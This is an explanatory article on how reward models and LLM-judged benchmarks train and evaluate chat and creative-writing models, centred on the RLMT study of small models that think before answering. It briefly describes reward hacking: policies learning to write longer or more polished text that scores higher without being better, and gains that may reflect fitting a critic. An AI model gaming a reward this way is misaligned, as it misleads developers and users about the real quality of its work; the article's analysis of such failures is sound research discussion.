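# Reward models as training signals for open-ended chat and writing quality in language models

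## How a learned score trains a chat model

A reward model is a language model adapted to score text by how much people are likely to prefer it. Developers mainly use it to train other language models. A chat model starts out by learning to predict the next word across a very large sample of writing, which makes it fluent but not especially useful to talk to. Developers then adjust it, partly with example answers and partly with reinforcement learning. In reinforcement learning, the model writes a response, some procedure assigns that response a number called the reward, and an algorithm changes the model's weights to make high-reward responses more likely. The model being trained is called the policy, and each response it writes during training is called a rollout.

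For some tasks, a simple rule can compute the score, which researchers call a verifiable reward. For an arithmetic problem, a program compares the policy's final answer with the known one and returns 1 or 0. For a coding problem, it runs tests on the code. Bhaskar, Ye and Chen (2025), in *Language Models that Think, Chat Better*, give meal plans and essay outlines as examples of ordinary requests that verifiable rewards don't cover.

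If a user asks a chat model for five vegetarian dinners that each take half an hour to cook, a program can count the dinners and search the text for "chicken". It can't check whether anybody would want to eat them, whether half an hour is realistic for the lentils, or whether the rest of the coriander bought for Monday's dinner would go unused. There is also no answer key, because thousands of different plans would be acceptable. A short story is even harder to score because a program can check less of it. *Rubric Curriculum RL* (2026), a paper on training for tasks of this kind, says that reasonable judges differ on creative quality and that the "true" order of creative texts is not always well defined.

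Readers who can't write down what makes a story good can usually pick the better of two. A reward model trained on many thousands of these choices can predict which of two stories a reader would choose, even if nobody has compared them. Training uses this prediction, expressed as a score, in place of an answer key. But the score only predicts a reader's choice, so if the chat model produces text that scores higher without being better (a failure known as reward hacking), training still reinforces it.

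### From choices to a score

*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) introduced InstructGPT, OpenAI's forerunner to ChatGPT. Most later systems use variations of its training method. The models are now outdated, but the paper documents the human side of the process in useful detail.

About 40 contractors wrote example answers, and OpenAI fine-tuned GPT-3 on roughly 13,000 prompts with such answers so that it would at least attempt what a prompt asked for. Practitioners call this supervised step before reinforcement learning a warm start. For some 33,000 prompts, the contractors then ranked between four and nine model-written responses at a time. Each ranking breaks down into preference pairs, each consisting of two responses to the same prompt and a record of which one the contractor ranked higher. Four responses yield 6 pairs,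 and nine yield 36.

To build the reward model, the InstructGPT team took a fine-tuned language model and replaced its last layer, which normally produces probabilities for the next word, with one that outputs a single number. A model that reads one response and returns one number is called a scalar reward model. InstructGPT's had 6 billion parameters even when the policy had 175 billion, because the smaller size saved a lot of computing power and training at the larger size could be unstable.

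Nobody tells the reward model what the right number is. The contractors supplied only choices, so the team needed a formula that connects numbers to choices, and the usual one is the Bradley-Terry model. If r(A) and r(B) are the scores of two responses to the same prompt, then

$$P(A \text{ preferred to } B) = \text{sigmoid}\big(r(A) - r(B)\big), \qquad \text{sigmoid}(z) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-z}}$$

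Suppose A scores 1.2 and B scores 0.2. The difference is 1, and the sigmoid of 1 is about 0.73, so the model predicts that people will choose A 73% of the time. Equal scores give 50%, and a gap of 3 gives 95%. Training adjusts the reward model's weights to make the recorded choices as probable as possible, by minimising the negative logarithm of the predicted probability of each choice. In this example, this penalty is 0.31 if the contractor picked A and 1.31 if the contractor picked B. The larger penalty leads to a larger adjustment, which moves the two scores closer together.

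The formula uses only the differences between scores for the same prompt. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023) prove in *Direct Preference Optimization* that adding the same amount to every score for a prompt changes neither the predicted choices nor the best policy. A 1.2 for a limerick therefore can't be compared with a 1.2 for a cover letter. The zero point is also arbitrary, and Ouyang and colleagues shifted their scores so that the example answers written by contractors averaged 0.

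The formula also makes a less safe assumption, that every text has one score and that the 27% of readers who would have chosen B are noise around it. This seems fine for judging which recipe has clearer steps, but it is more doubtful for fiction. If half of all readers want spare prose and half want ornate prose, a spare story and an ornate one will get about the same fitted score, just as they would if no reader cared about the difference.

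### How well the forecasts match people

A reward model's accuracy has to be judged against how often people agree with one another. The contractors who produced InstructGPT's training data agreed on 72.6% of comparisons, and a separate group who had produced none of the data agreed on 77.3%, where chance would be 50%. Ouyang and colleagues split the contractors into five groups, trained reward models on four groups' choices, and used them to predict the fifth's. The models predicted 69.6% of those choices correctly, compared with 72.4% for the contractors whose choices they were trained on.

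InstructGPT's reward model was about 72% accurate at predicting raters' preferences, close to the 72.6% rate at which two raters agreed with each other, but a predictor can sometimes score higher than that rate. If every pair were equally contested, 72.6% agreement would mean that each rater sides with the majority about 84% of the time, so a program that always chose the majority's favourite would be right 84% of the time. If instead some pairs were obvious to everyone and the rest were coin-flips, the best possible accuracy would be about 73%. The reward model was therefore somewhere between nearly as accurate as possible and about eleven points short, and the agreement figures alone are not enough to determine where in that range it fell.

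Earlier work suggests that some pairs are much harder to judge than others. In *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020), researchers comparing summaries agreed with each other 73% of the time overall. Agreement was about 80% on the easiest pairs, which set a sample from a weaker model against a human-written summary, and about 65% on the hardest, which set two samples from the same reinforcement-learned policy against each other. Pairs from the same policy matter most in training, because those are the outputs a reward model has to tell apart.

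The researchers agreed more often when they had discussed the comparisons, about 95% of the time. This suggests that much of the disagreement came from haste or from different readings of the task, at least for summaries, which can be checked against a source text. Discussion would probably lead to less agreement on whether a poem is moving.

*Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019) reports agreement on a harder task, picking the best of four texts. The paper's authors agreed with each other about 60% of the time, compared with 25% for random guessing. They agreed with the hired labelers on only 38% of choices about sentiment and 46% about summaries. The paper also warns that if the same labelers supply the training data and grade the result, a good grade shows that training has fitted those labelers' judgements, but not whether those judgements capture what anyone cares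 about. This warning applies to nearly all later work.

The method worked despite this noise. Contractors preferred the answers of the 175-billion-parameter InstructGPT to those of plain GPT-3 85% of the time. Much of that gain came from training on example answers, so the fairer comparison is with a model trained on example answers alone, which InstructGPT beat about 73% of the time. A reward model that gets more than a quarter of individual choices wrong can still train a policy well, presumably because random errors cancel out over tens of thousands of rollouts. A systematic error, such as slightly overrating long answers, recurs on every prompt, so the policy learns to write longer answers.

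### Training against the score

With a reward model in hand, the reinforcement learning itself is a loop. Lambert, in *Reinforcement Learning*, a chapter of an online textbook, describes it roughly as follows:

1. The policy receives a prompt and writes a response.
2. The reward model reads the prompt and the response and returns a score.
3. A frozen copy of the policy from before training computes how probable it would have been to write the same response. The more the policy's own probability has risen above that, the more the procedure subtracts from the score.
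4. An optimiser nudges the policy's weights so that responses with a good result become more probable and those with a bad result less so.

The third step is the KL penalty, after the Kullback-Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one probability distribution lies from another. To compute it, one divides the response's probability under the policy by its probability under the frozen starting model, takes the logarithm, and averages over many responses. It is zero when nothing has changed. The whole objective is then

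$$\text{maximise} \quad \mathbb{E}\,[\,r(x, y)\,] \; - \; \beta \cdot \mathrm{KL}(\text{policy} \,\|\, \text{starting model})$$

where x is the prompt, y is the policy's response, and β (beta) sets the price of moving away from the start. Rafailov and colleagues give two reasons for paying that price. The reward model is only accurate on text like the text it has learned from, so a policy that wanders far off soon has scores that mean nothing. And without a penalty the policy tends to collapse onto a single high-scoring answer.

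This objective has an exact solution, which makes it easy to see what β does. In the best possible policy,

$$\text{new probability of } y \;\propto\; \text{old probability of } y \times \exp\big(r(x, y)/\beta\big)$$

Reinforcement learning on preferences can reduce the variety of a model's writing even when the scores are perfectly accurate. One reason is that optimisation can turn a moderate preference into a near certainty. In a simple example, a prompt has only two possible stories. The starting model writes a conventional one 80% of the time and a strange one 20% of the time, and the reward model assigns them scores of 0 and 1. With β = 1, the strange story's share rises to 40%. With β = 0.5 it rises to 65%, and with β = 0.1 to 99.98%. Yet under the Bradley-Terry formula, a one-point gap means that 27% of readers would have chosen the conventional one.

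Because the formula multiplies the old probability, the result also depends heavily on the starting model. A kind of story that the starting model would almost never write needs a huge score to become common, and in practice the policy would never produce one for the reward model to score. Real training stops after a limited number of steps, before it reaches the exact optimum, so the formula describes which way the probabilities move more than where they end up.

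### GRPO and its alternatives

The loop does not define a "good result". A score of 1.2 might be excellent for one prompt and poor for another. *DeepSeekMath* (2024), a paper on mathematical reasoning from the Chinese company DeepSeek, introduced a now very common solution called Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO). In GRPO, the policy writes a group of responses to the same prompt, and each response counts as good or bad relative to the others.

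Suppose the policy writes four openings for a ghost story, and the reward model scores them 2, 1, 1 and 0. The average is 1 and the standard deviation is about 0.71. GRPO calculates each opening's advantage by subtracting the average from its score and dividing by the standard deviation, which gives +1.41, 0, 0 and −1.41. The update makes every token (a word or part of a word) of the first opening more probable and every token of the last one less probable. The middle two have advantages of 0, so their scores don't raise or lower the probability of their tokens. *DeepSeekMath* used groups of 64, with a β of 0.04.

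Subtracting the average removes the arbitrary zero point of the Bradley-Terry scores. Dividing by the standard deviation has a drawback: scores of 0.2, 0.1, 0.1 and 0 produce the same advantages as 2, 1, 1 and 0. A group of four nearly equal stories, whose scores may differ only by noise, therefore changes the policy as much as a group with a clear winner. This seems like a real concern for open-ended writing, where the rollouts of one policy are often similar in quality. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), an edition of Lambert's textbook, notes more generally that this way of computing advantages has trade-offs in its biases. When each response gets a single score, every token in it also gets the same advantage, so a fine story with one dreadful paragraph has that paragraph reinforced along with the rest.

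Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO) and Direct Preference Optimization (DPO) are also common. PPO, which InstructGPT used, trains an additional large model to estimate how well a response is likely to turn out, whereas GRPO uses the group average. DPO, from Rafailov and colleagues, rearranges the formula for the optimum so that the ratio of new to old probability serves as the score. It trains the policy on preference pairs without a separate reward model.

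These algorithms work the same way whether the score comes from a scalar reward model or another source. A generative reward model writes a judgement, often with some reasoning, and then gives a score or picks the better response. A rubric-based reward comes from a judge model that checks the response against a written list of criteria. Written judgements and rubrics take more computing per response than a scalar model, which outputs only a number, but a developer can read them to see what went wrong.

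### The benchmarks and their judges

A rising reward shows that the policy has learned to write text that the reward model scores higher. Researchers need a second measurement to find out whether the text has improved, and for chat and writing they mostly use a few benchmarks. In all five benchmarks below, a language model grades the responses. This judge is usually a different model from the reward model, but it may have the same weaknesses.

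**AlpacaEval 2** has 805 instructions. The model under test and a baseline model, GPT-4 Turbo, both answer each one, and a judge estimates the probability that the tested model's answer is the better of the two. The average is the win rate, from 0 to 100%. Its known flaw is length. Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues (2024), in *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval*, asked GPT-4 Turbo to be concise and then to be as detailed as possible, and its win rate against its own standard answers went from 22.9% to 64.3%. Their remedy is a regression that explains each verdict by three terms:

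$$P(\text{win}) = \text{sigmoid}(\text{model} + \text{length difference} + \text{instruction difficulty})$$

After fitting the model, they set its length term to zero and recompute the win rate as if both answers were equally long. With this correction, the same two prompts moved the win rate only from 41.9% to 51.6%. This is a great improvement, but the remaining difference of nearly ten points is still larger than the gain from many training methods. The published version uses GPT-4 Turbo as both judge and baseline. Bhaskar and colleagues use GPT-4o as the judge instead, so their numbers are not directly comparable to those on the public leaderboard.

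*WildBench* (Lin, Deng and colleagues, 2024) uses 1,024 tasks selected from more than a million real chat logs, leaving out those that several strong models had all rated as easy. Each task has a checklist of five to ten questions, such as whether an essay contains the 1,200 words that the user asked for. The judge works through the checklist, compares the response with one from a reference model, and picks one of five verdicts. Bhaskar and colleagues score these verdicts as −100 (much worse), −50, 0, 50 and 100 (much better), then take the average. Their reference is a GPT-4 model, and an average of zero means that the model being tested is about as good as the reference. A score of 50 could come from a model that is slightly better on every task, or from one that is much better on half of them and level on the rest. Lin and colleagues also allow for length by converting a slight win into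 a tie when the winning response is longer by more than a chosen number of characters.

**Arena-Hard v2** consists of 500 difficult queries from real users. *From Crowdsourced Data to High-Quality Benchmarks* (2024) describes the automatic pipeline that selected the original Arena-Hard's queries from crowdsourced prompts. Bhaskar and colleagues use GPT-4.1 as the judge for version 2, correct for style, and report scores on a scale of 0 to 100. They note that a high proportion of the queries involve mathematics and coding, so it is the least relevant of the three chat benchmarks to conversation.

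EQ-Bench Creative Writing v3 is the main test of fiction in this field. According to CodeSOTA, a site that catalogues benchmarks, each model responds to 32 prompts three times, producing 96 pieces. The prompts test skills that models are weak in, including humour, romance and keeping track of where characters are in a room. A judge, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, first scores each piece against a rubric. It then compares pieces from different models in pairs, and Glicko-2, a rating system used in chess, turns the wins and their margins into a ranking. Bhaskar and colleagues use only a score from 0 to 100, with GPT-4.1 as the judge.

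WritingBench (Wu, Mei and colleagues, 2025) is broader. Only 242 of its 1,239 prompts belong to literature and art; the rest cover academic, financial, legal, educational and marketing text. A language model writes five criteria for each prompt. A critic model, fine-tuned from a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model on 50,000 examples, then marks the response from 1 to 10 on each criterion, and the average is the score. With criteria written for each prompt, the grading agreed with people 83% of the time, against 65% and 59% for two versions with fixed criteria. The grading of long pieces is a little worrying, because the tested models may write up to 16,000 tokens, while Wu and colleagues report capping the critic's input at 2,048.

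### How far to trust the grades

The usual defence of a model judge is that its rankings match those of Chatbot Arena, a website where users send a prompt to two anonymous models and vote for the better reply. Length control raised AlpacaEval's rank correlation with the Arena from 0.94 to 0.98. WildBench reports a correlation of 0.98 among the top models, and the original Arena-Hard reports 98.6% agreement, at a cost of $20 per evaluation.

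These figures come from comparing models of widely varying ability, which is much easier than telling two versions of one model apart. The Arena is also an imperfect reference, which Dubois and colleagues call a "silver standard", and they suspect that its users may attend to surface features. Surge AI, a company with a commercial interest in human evaluation, argues more sharply that people voting on writing often spend a few seconds on a pair of responses. They therefore reward confident prose and polished formatting, it says, and miss errors such as a character who sits down in a diner booth and later falls out of a chair. Its own leaderboard relies on expert writers who read more slowly. Despite the company's interest, the diner example is the kind of error that a quick vote would miss, and a judge that agrees closely with quick votes may well miss it too.

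Model rankings seem to hold fairly well when the judge changes, but absolute scores do not. *POLARIS* (2026), a paper on training small models to write long stories, re-ran the pairwise part of EQ-Bench's creative test on five models with a judge from a different company, Claude Sonnet 5. The order stayed the same and the ratings correlated at 0.99. The order also held on another writing test, LongBench-Write, but the new judge scored every model's quality 15 to 21 points lower. Five models is a small sample, and two language models that agree could both miss the same flaws. *Rubric Curriculum RL* runs each judgement seven times to average out the randomness in the judge, and still treats its results as a sign of relative quality rather than a precise measurement.

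Scores were already high in 2025. On the 0-to-100 version of EQ-Bench Creative Writing, Bhaskar and colleagues measured 90.3 for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, 77.8 for GPT-4o and 59.4 for Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct. On WritingBench, Wu and colleagues gave DeepSeek-R1 the highest score among the general-purpose models, 8.55 out of 10, followed by Qwen-Max at 8.37 and ChatGPT-4o at 8.16. These models are all well over a year old. Neither paper reports scores for the leading models of late 2026, and CodeSOTA's page for the EQ-Bench test lists no results. Newer models probably score close to the top of both scales, where absolute scores have little room to separate them and pairwise ratings are needed.

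In WritingBench, Wu and colleagues used their critic model to select the better half of 24,000 training examples, then fine-tuned two small models on that half. Llama-3.1-8B's score on the benchmark rose from 6.35 to 8.49 and Qwen-2.5-7B's from 7.43 to 8.49, which put both above ChatGPT-4o. The same critic also scored the benchmark, so some of the gain probably reflects a closer match to the critic's preferences rather than better writing.

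## Training small chat models to think before they answer

A reward model scores a finished response, so the policy can first write notes, which can be left out of the scoring. Models for mathematics and programming already work roughly like this. They write a reasoning trace, in which they try an approach, check it and sometimes start over, then give an answer that a program can verify.

Thinking before answering improves models' scores much more in mathematics than in writing. *R2-Write* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compared thinking and non-thinking versions of several open models. With thinking, Alibaba's Qwen3-30B-A3B rose from 24.6% to 73.9% on the 2025 AIME, a hard American school mathematics competition, but only from 78.2 to 79.1 out of 100 on WritingBench. Across three pairs of models and two writing benchmarks, the gains were between 0.3% and 1.2%.

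Claude Sonnet 4.5 also labeled the steps in the traces. In mathematics, checking answers and backing out of wrong approaches helped the models a lot. On writing tasks, the models mostly set subgoals and hardly ever checked their work or backtracked. Thinking may be of little use for writing, but models of this kind practice thinking mostly on problems with known answers, so they may never have learned to do it well for anything else.

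Bhaskar and colleagues tested the second possibility by using a reward model to train small models to think about ordinary requests. They call the method reinforcement learning with model-rewarded thinking, or RLMT.

### The objective and the recipe

RLMT has the objective

$$\text{maximise} \quad \mathbb{E}_{x}\;\mathbb{E}_{(z,\,y)\,\sim\,\text{policy}}\,[\,r(x, y)\,]$$

where x is the prompt, z is the reasoning trace and y is the response. The policy writes both z and y, but the reward r depends only on x and y.

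The trace still changes during training. Suppose a user asks for a week of dinners and mentions, halfway through a long message, that the oven is broken. The policy generates eight rollouts. In two of them, the trace lists the broken oven as a constraint, and the plans that follow avoid oven dishes. If the reward model scores those two plans higher, GRPO makes everything in those two rollouts more probable, including the note about the oven and any nonsense in the traces. Over tens of thousands of rollouts, useful habits should be reinforced more than nonsense, because nonsense precedes good and bad plans about equally often.

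The policies are two small models, Meta's Llama-3.1-8B and Alibaba's Qwen-2.5-7B. Both come in a base version, which has only learned to predict text, and an Instruct version, which the developer has already trained to chat. For the warm start, Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash wrote responses to about 6,000 prompts. Gemini's own reasoning is hidden from users, so the team asked it to write a detailed plan before each response, and the small models learned to think from these plans.

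Reinforcement learning used about 7,500 prompts from WildChat, a collection of real conversations with ChatGPT. The policy generated 8 rollouts per prompt, and an open scalar reward model, Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B-v0.2, scored them. The run was small, with one pass through the prompts, 120 updates and about 61,000 rollouts. The KL penalty had a β of 0.001, a fortieth of the value in *DeepSeekMath*, so it only weakly penalized the policy for moving away from its starting point.

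For each thinking model, the team trained a second model to answer directly, using the same prompts, reward model and settings. For its warm start, they removed the plans from Gemini's responses, so the second model imitated planned responses without learning to write plans. This is a good control. The main remaining difference is that the thinking model uses more computation on each reply, about 260 extra tokens on average for the Llama base model.

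### What thinking adds in chat

The table gives the scores after GRPO, with the twin that answers directly first and the thinking model second.

| Starting model | WildBench | AlpacaEval 2 | Arena-Hard v2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 42.0 / 50.4 | 45.6 / 58.7 | 19.9 / 22.9 |
| Qwen-2.5-7B-Instruct | 37.4 / 46.3 | 41.6 / 50.5 | 16.3 / 20.8 |
| Llama-3.1-8B (base) | 33.2 / 38.1 | 46.7 / 52.3 | 16.3 / 15.9 |
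| Qwen-2.5-7B (base) | 28.9 / 31.0 | 51.0 / 54.0 | 13.1 / 19.1 |

Models trained to think score higher in eleven of the twelve comparisons. The 8.4-point WildBench gap for Llama-Instruct is equivalent to about one response in six moving up by one verdict, for example from level with the reference to slightly better. The results have no error bars, so the smaller gaps warrant some caution, but the direction is consistent. It also held with PPO or DPO in place of GRPO, except for one tie in the chat average (Llama base with PPO).

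Reinforcement learning accounts for more of the improvement than thinking does. Llama-Instruct's average score on the three chat benchmarks was 10.1 as Meta released it and 18.5 after the warm start without plans. Reinforcement learning without thinking raised the average to 35.8. The thinking version reached 44.0, so thinking added about half as much as reinforcement learning.

After the warm start, reinforcement learning widened the gap between the thinking and direct-answering twins in the Instruct models but narrowed it in the base models. The gap grew from 0.9 to 8.2 points for Llama-Instruct and from 4.0 to 7.4 for Qwen-Instruct, while it shrank from 4.4 to 3.3 for the Llama base model and from 6.8 to 3.7 for the Qwen base model. The reward therefore seemed to make thinking more useful only in the Instruct models. In the base models, imitating Gemini's plans had already produced the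 whole advantage of thinking, and reinforcement learning helped the direct-answering twin slightly more.

Llama-Instruct's traces did change sensibly. Bhaskar and colleagues had GPT-4.1-mini compare the traces it produced on WildBench's 1,024 prompts before and after reinforcement learning. Before training, the model tended to outline sections and subsections, then work down a checklist. Afterwards, it more often listed the constraints first, grouped ideas by theme, and went back to refine earlier parts of the plan. This refining is fairly close to the revising that Liu and colleagues found missing from the traces of larger models.

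Telling a model to think is no substitute for training it to do so. Prompting Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct, a model almost nine times larger, to plan before responding lowered its WildBench score from 16.3 to −14.5 and its AlpacaEval 2 score from 42.0 to 21.8. RLMT also did better than TPO, an earlier method that rewarded thinking through its effect on the response. Starting from the warm-started Llama base model, RLMT reached a chat average of 35.4, compared with 27.0 for TPO.

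The best RLMT model, built on Llama-Instruct, also scored above GPT-4o (46.2) and Claude 3.7 Sonnet (47.8) on WildBench. It seems unlikely that an 8-billion-parameter model was really a better assistant than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and the result probably reflects the choice of benchmark as much as the model's ability. On Arena-Hard v2, which has more mathematics and code, the model scored 22.9, against 32.1 for GPT-4o and 39.3 for Claude. The team also ran WildBench with reference responses from a version of Gemini 2.5 Flash instead of the older GPT-4 model. The RLMT model then scored −15.8, so the judge usually preferred Gemini's responses. Its non-thinking twin scored −27.5, so thinking still helped in this harder comparison.

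### How much thinking

After training, the team varied the length of the Llama base model's thinking traces. When they cut every trace off before 128 tokens, the chat average fell from 35.4 to 27.2. When they extended the traces past 512 tokens, by appending a sentence that began "Wait" and asked for a better plan, the average rose from 35.4 to 37.5.

The first result is weaker evidence for thinking than it appears. The model with truncated traces scored 27.2, below the 32.1 of its non-thinking counterpart. A model that has learned to answer from a complete plan probably does badly with an incomplete one, so part of the drop comes from the interruption itself. The rise to 37.5 is more informative and suggests that the model stopped thinking a little too early.

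Since the reward depends only on the response, a longer trace doesn't lower the reward until the output hits the limit on total length. *Nemotron 3 Nano* (2025), a report on one of NVIDIA's open models, says that outputs grew rapidly during this kind of training and that most of the increase was in the trace. Its developers added a bonus for the shorter traces within each group. *Nemotron-Cascade* (2025), also from NVIDIA, handles runaway traces through the reward model, which normally receives only the text after the trace. If the trace never ends, the reward model receives the whole unfinished output and usually gives it a low score.

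### Training without a warm start

In a second set of runs, which the team calls "zero" training, they applied reinforcement learning directly to the base models. The prompt began with a short instruction to put the reasoning between one pair of tags and the response between another. Before this training, the Llama base model scored about −88 on WildBench, close to the lowest possible score. GRPO raised its score to 7.2 with thinking and −4.8 without. Qwen's score rose from about −66 to 22.2 with thinking and 13.4 without.

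Both thinking models beat the official Instruct versions on the chat average, by 15.6 to 10.1 for Llama and 29.0 to 23.1 for Qwen. Their training used about 7,500 prompts, compared with more than 25 million examples in Meta's pipeline for Llama-Instruct. Outside chat, however, the Llama model trailed Llama-Instruct in creative writing, instruction following, and general knowledge, where it scored 56.2 to Llama-Instruct's 70.0 on MMLU-Redux.

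The choice of algorithm mattered more in Zero training than in training after a warm start. PPO worked about as well as GRPO on WildBench for Llama (10.4 with thinking), but it left Qwen where it had started, at −65.8. DPO left Llama at −68.9. DPO learned from pairs of responses that the untrained model had written, and probably few of those responses were good.

*Advancing General-Purpose Reasoning Models with Modular Gradient Surgery* (Cai, Liang and colleagues, 2026) repeated the zero recipe on Qwen-2.5-7B with a newer reward model, Skywork-V2, and two passes through the data. The model scored 44.7 on WildBench, twice the original score. This shows that the original run had not reached the limit of the method, though the replication is not fully independent because Xi Ye worked on both papers.

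### Thinking learned from mathematics

Models that learned to think from mathematics mostly don't chat well, which suggests that thinking is not one general skill. Bhaskar and colleagues measured WildBench scores of −10.2 and −29.8 for two small models that DeepSeek had trained to imitate the traces of its reasoning model R1. OpenThinker2-7B, another model of this type, scored 15.8, and RLMT raised its score only to 21.7, well below the 46.3 of the RLMT model built on Qwen-Instruct.

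These models differ in many ways besides their training problems. The cleanest comparison comes from Cai and colleagues, who gave the same Qwen base model two passes of either chat or mathematics:

| Training | WildBench | AlpacaEval 2 | Mathematics average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chat only | 44.7 | 57.2 | 54.8 |
| Mathematics only | −27.1 | 4.4 | 61.3 |

Chat training gave up 6.5 points in mathematics, while mathematics training gave up more than 50 in chat.

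Mathematics training doesn't necessarily damage a chat model that already works. When Bhaskar and colleagues trained their warm-started thinking Llama on mathematics alone, its WildBench score barely changed, from −1.6 to −1.8, and it scored 24.7% on MATH-500, a set of competition problems. Training on chat alone gave 38.1 on WildBench and 19.4% on MATH-500, while a half-and-half mixture gave 33.2 and 24.0%. The mixture therefore kept nearly all of the gain in mathematics and most of the gain on WildBench, but it lost more on AlpacaEval 2, scoring 39.0 against 52.3 for chat alone.

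Training on chat and mathematics one after the other can go much worse. Cai and colleagues trained a Llama model on chat and then on mathematics, and its chat average ended at −0.1, compared with 29.2 after chat training alone. Qwen's fell much less, from 47.9 to 41.0. The policy's choice of words usually became more predictable during mathematics training and less predictable during chat training. They think a model trained on mathematics first has trouble learning chat afterwards because its predictable word choice leaves it trying too few different responses to learn from the reward.

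### The choice of prompts and reward model

The team repeated the Llama base model's training with different prompts. Using prompts from UltraFeedback, a popular dataset for preference training, lowered the thinking model's chat average from 35.4 to 32.2. Using a random sample from Tülu 3, a broad training collection with many mathematics problems and attempts to provoke harmful answers, lowered it to 25.5. The kind of prompt mattered more than the number. With 2,000 WildChat prompts, the model scored 37.7 on WildBench, against 38.1 with the full set, though its AlpacaEval 2 score kept rising as the team added more.

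The choice of reward model mattered most. The team compared their default with Skywork-V2, a newer version trained on more carefully selected data, and with ArmoRM, an older and weaker model. All three are built on 8-billion-parameter Llama models.

| Thinking Llama (from base) | WildBench | AlpacaEval 2 | Creative writing | MMLU-Redux |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Warm start only | −1.6 | 29.7 | 75.1 | 61.1 |
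| + GRPO with ArmoRM | −5.9 | 43.3 | 63.3 | 54.6 |
| + GRPO with default Skywork | 38.1 | 52.3 | 80.9 | 61.7 |
| + GRPO with Skywork-V2 | 40.9 | 53.2 | 80.4 | 47.7 |

Training against ArmoRM raised the model's AlpacaEval score by nearly 14 points but made it slightly worse on WildBench and much worse at creative writing. The run would have seemed successful if judged by AlpacaEval alone.

A reward model that is better for chat does not necessarily preserve other abilities better. The last column shows that the thinking model lost 13 points on general knowledge with Skywork-V2, the best of the three reward models for chat. It lost less with ArmoRM, and the default reward model caused no such loss. Bhaskar and colleagues conclude that a strong reward model can raise chat scores while preserving other abilities, but these results don't support that very well.

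Thinking kept its advantage in chat with all three reward models. The advantage also held when GPT-4.1-mini wrote the warm-start examples instead of Gemini (36.7 with thinking, 33.2 without), so it doesn't depend on having Gemini as the teacher.

### Where the creative-writing gain comes from

The best RLMT model scored 84.3 on EQ-Bench Creative Writing, compared with 55.0 for Meta's original Llama-Instruct. Thinking contributed very little to this 29-point gain.

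| Starting model | Untrained by the team | Warm start, no plans | + GRPO, no thinking | GRPO with thinking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 55.0 | 78.5 | 83.6 | 84.3 |
| Qwen-2.5-7B-Instruct | 49.8 | 65.4 | 72.6 | 75.6 |
| Llama-3.1-8B (base) | 30.2 | 75.2 | 84.2 | 80.9 |
| Qwen-2.5-7B (base) | 39.1 | 61.9 | 60.9 | 65.7 |

For Llama-Instruct, a warm start of imitating 6,000 of Gemini's responses accounted for 23.5 of the 29.3 points gained. Reinforcement learning without thinking added 5.1 points, and thinking added 0.7. In chat, by contrast, the same warm start raised Llama-Instruct's WildBench score by 19 points, and reinforcement learning then added 30.

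The zero runs support the same conclusion. With no examples to imitate, reinforcement learning against the same reward model brought the thinking Llama only to 49.0 in creative writing and the thinking Qwen to 54.0. Training against the reward model could improve prose that was already decent, but it couldn't bring a base model to the level that imitation reached in two passes over 6,000 examples. This is probably because a base model rarely writes a good story, so there is rarely one to reinforce.

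The warm-start gain doesn't seem to come from any preference the judge, GPT-4.1, might have for prose from its own model family. When GPT-4.1-mini wrote the examples, the warm-started Llama base model scored 67.7 without plans, lower than the 75.2 it got from Gemini's examples.

Thinking lowered the Llama base model's creative-writing score from 84.2 to 80.9, but the effect changed with the training setup. Thinking raised the score by 0.7 with the warm start from GPT-4.1-mini and by 10.6 with PPO, and lowered it by 7.9 with ArmoRM. Across the four starting models and three algorithms, the thinking version scored higher in 10 of 12 pairs, with a median gain of about 2.7 points. Both exceptions were the Llama base model. Thinking probably helps a little with fiction, but the size of the effect varies so much between runs that no single pair is good evidence for it.

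Bhaskar and colleagues suggest that thinking helps writing because the model can plan a narrative, keep it consistent with earlier events and balance the requirements of the prompt. These benefits seem plausible for long or heavily constrained pieces. There is little sign that thinking also makes writing more original. *Do Large Language Models Always Tell The Same Stories?* (2026) measured how much each model's stories resemble one another. Turning thinking on made Qwen3's stories more alike (a self-similarity score of 89.8, against 83.5 with thinking off), while the thinking version of OLMo 3.1, another open model, wrote slightly more varied stories than the ordinary version. The paper concludes that thinking has at most a mild effect on variety.

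### What got worse

The clearest decline is in following exact instructions. IFEval is a set of 541 prompts with conditions that a program can check, such as a ban on commas. Llama-Instruct originally scored 75.6 on it, then 72.3 after the warm start with plans and 57.1 after RLMT. The non-thinking version also fell, to 61.2, so thinking is not the main cause. The thinking Llama trained from the base model dropped from 56.0 to 36.4 during reinforcement learning. Bhaskar and colleagues blame the reward model, which has trouble telling whether a response has obeyed such rules. It may well give a graceful paragraph with commas a higher score than a stilted one without them.

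NVIDIA's developers ran into the same problem with a much larger reward model, so a bigger model evidently isn't enough to fix it. *Nemotron-Cascade* used a 72-billion-parameter scalar reward model to train an 8-billion-parameter thinking policy. The policy's score on the original Arena-Hard rose from 71.7 to 89.9, but its IFEval score fell from 66.3 to 45.5. The report attributes the drop to conflicts between the qualities people prefer and strict constraints.

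A rule-based reward for meeting the conditions helps more directly. Cai and colleagues added one to a mixture of chat and mathematics, and instruction-following scores rose from 22.1 to 33.2 for Qwen and from 20.7 to 25.4 for Llama, with no real loss in chat. However, such a reward doesn't measure writing quality. *Nemotron-Cascade* reports that a naive version lowered the Arena-Hard score, because a badly written summary still earns the full reward if it stays under the word limit.

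Most other abilities held up reasonably well. Llama-Instruct's scores on MMLU-Redux (70.0) and MATH-500 (45.2%) did not change, though it got slightly worse at logic puzzles and at recalling facts about obscure people and places.

### The blind human test

All the gains so far were measured with model judges. To check them, the team ranked three responses to each of 50 random WildBench prompts without knowing which model had written which. The responses came from the thinking Llama trained from the base model, its non-thinking counterpart, and Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct. The thinking model beat its counterpart on 62% of the prompts and the 70B model on 60%.

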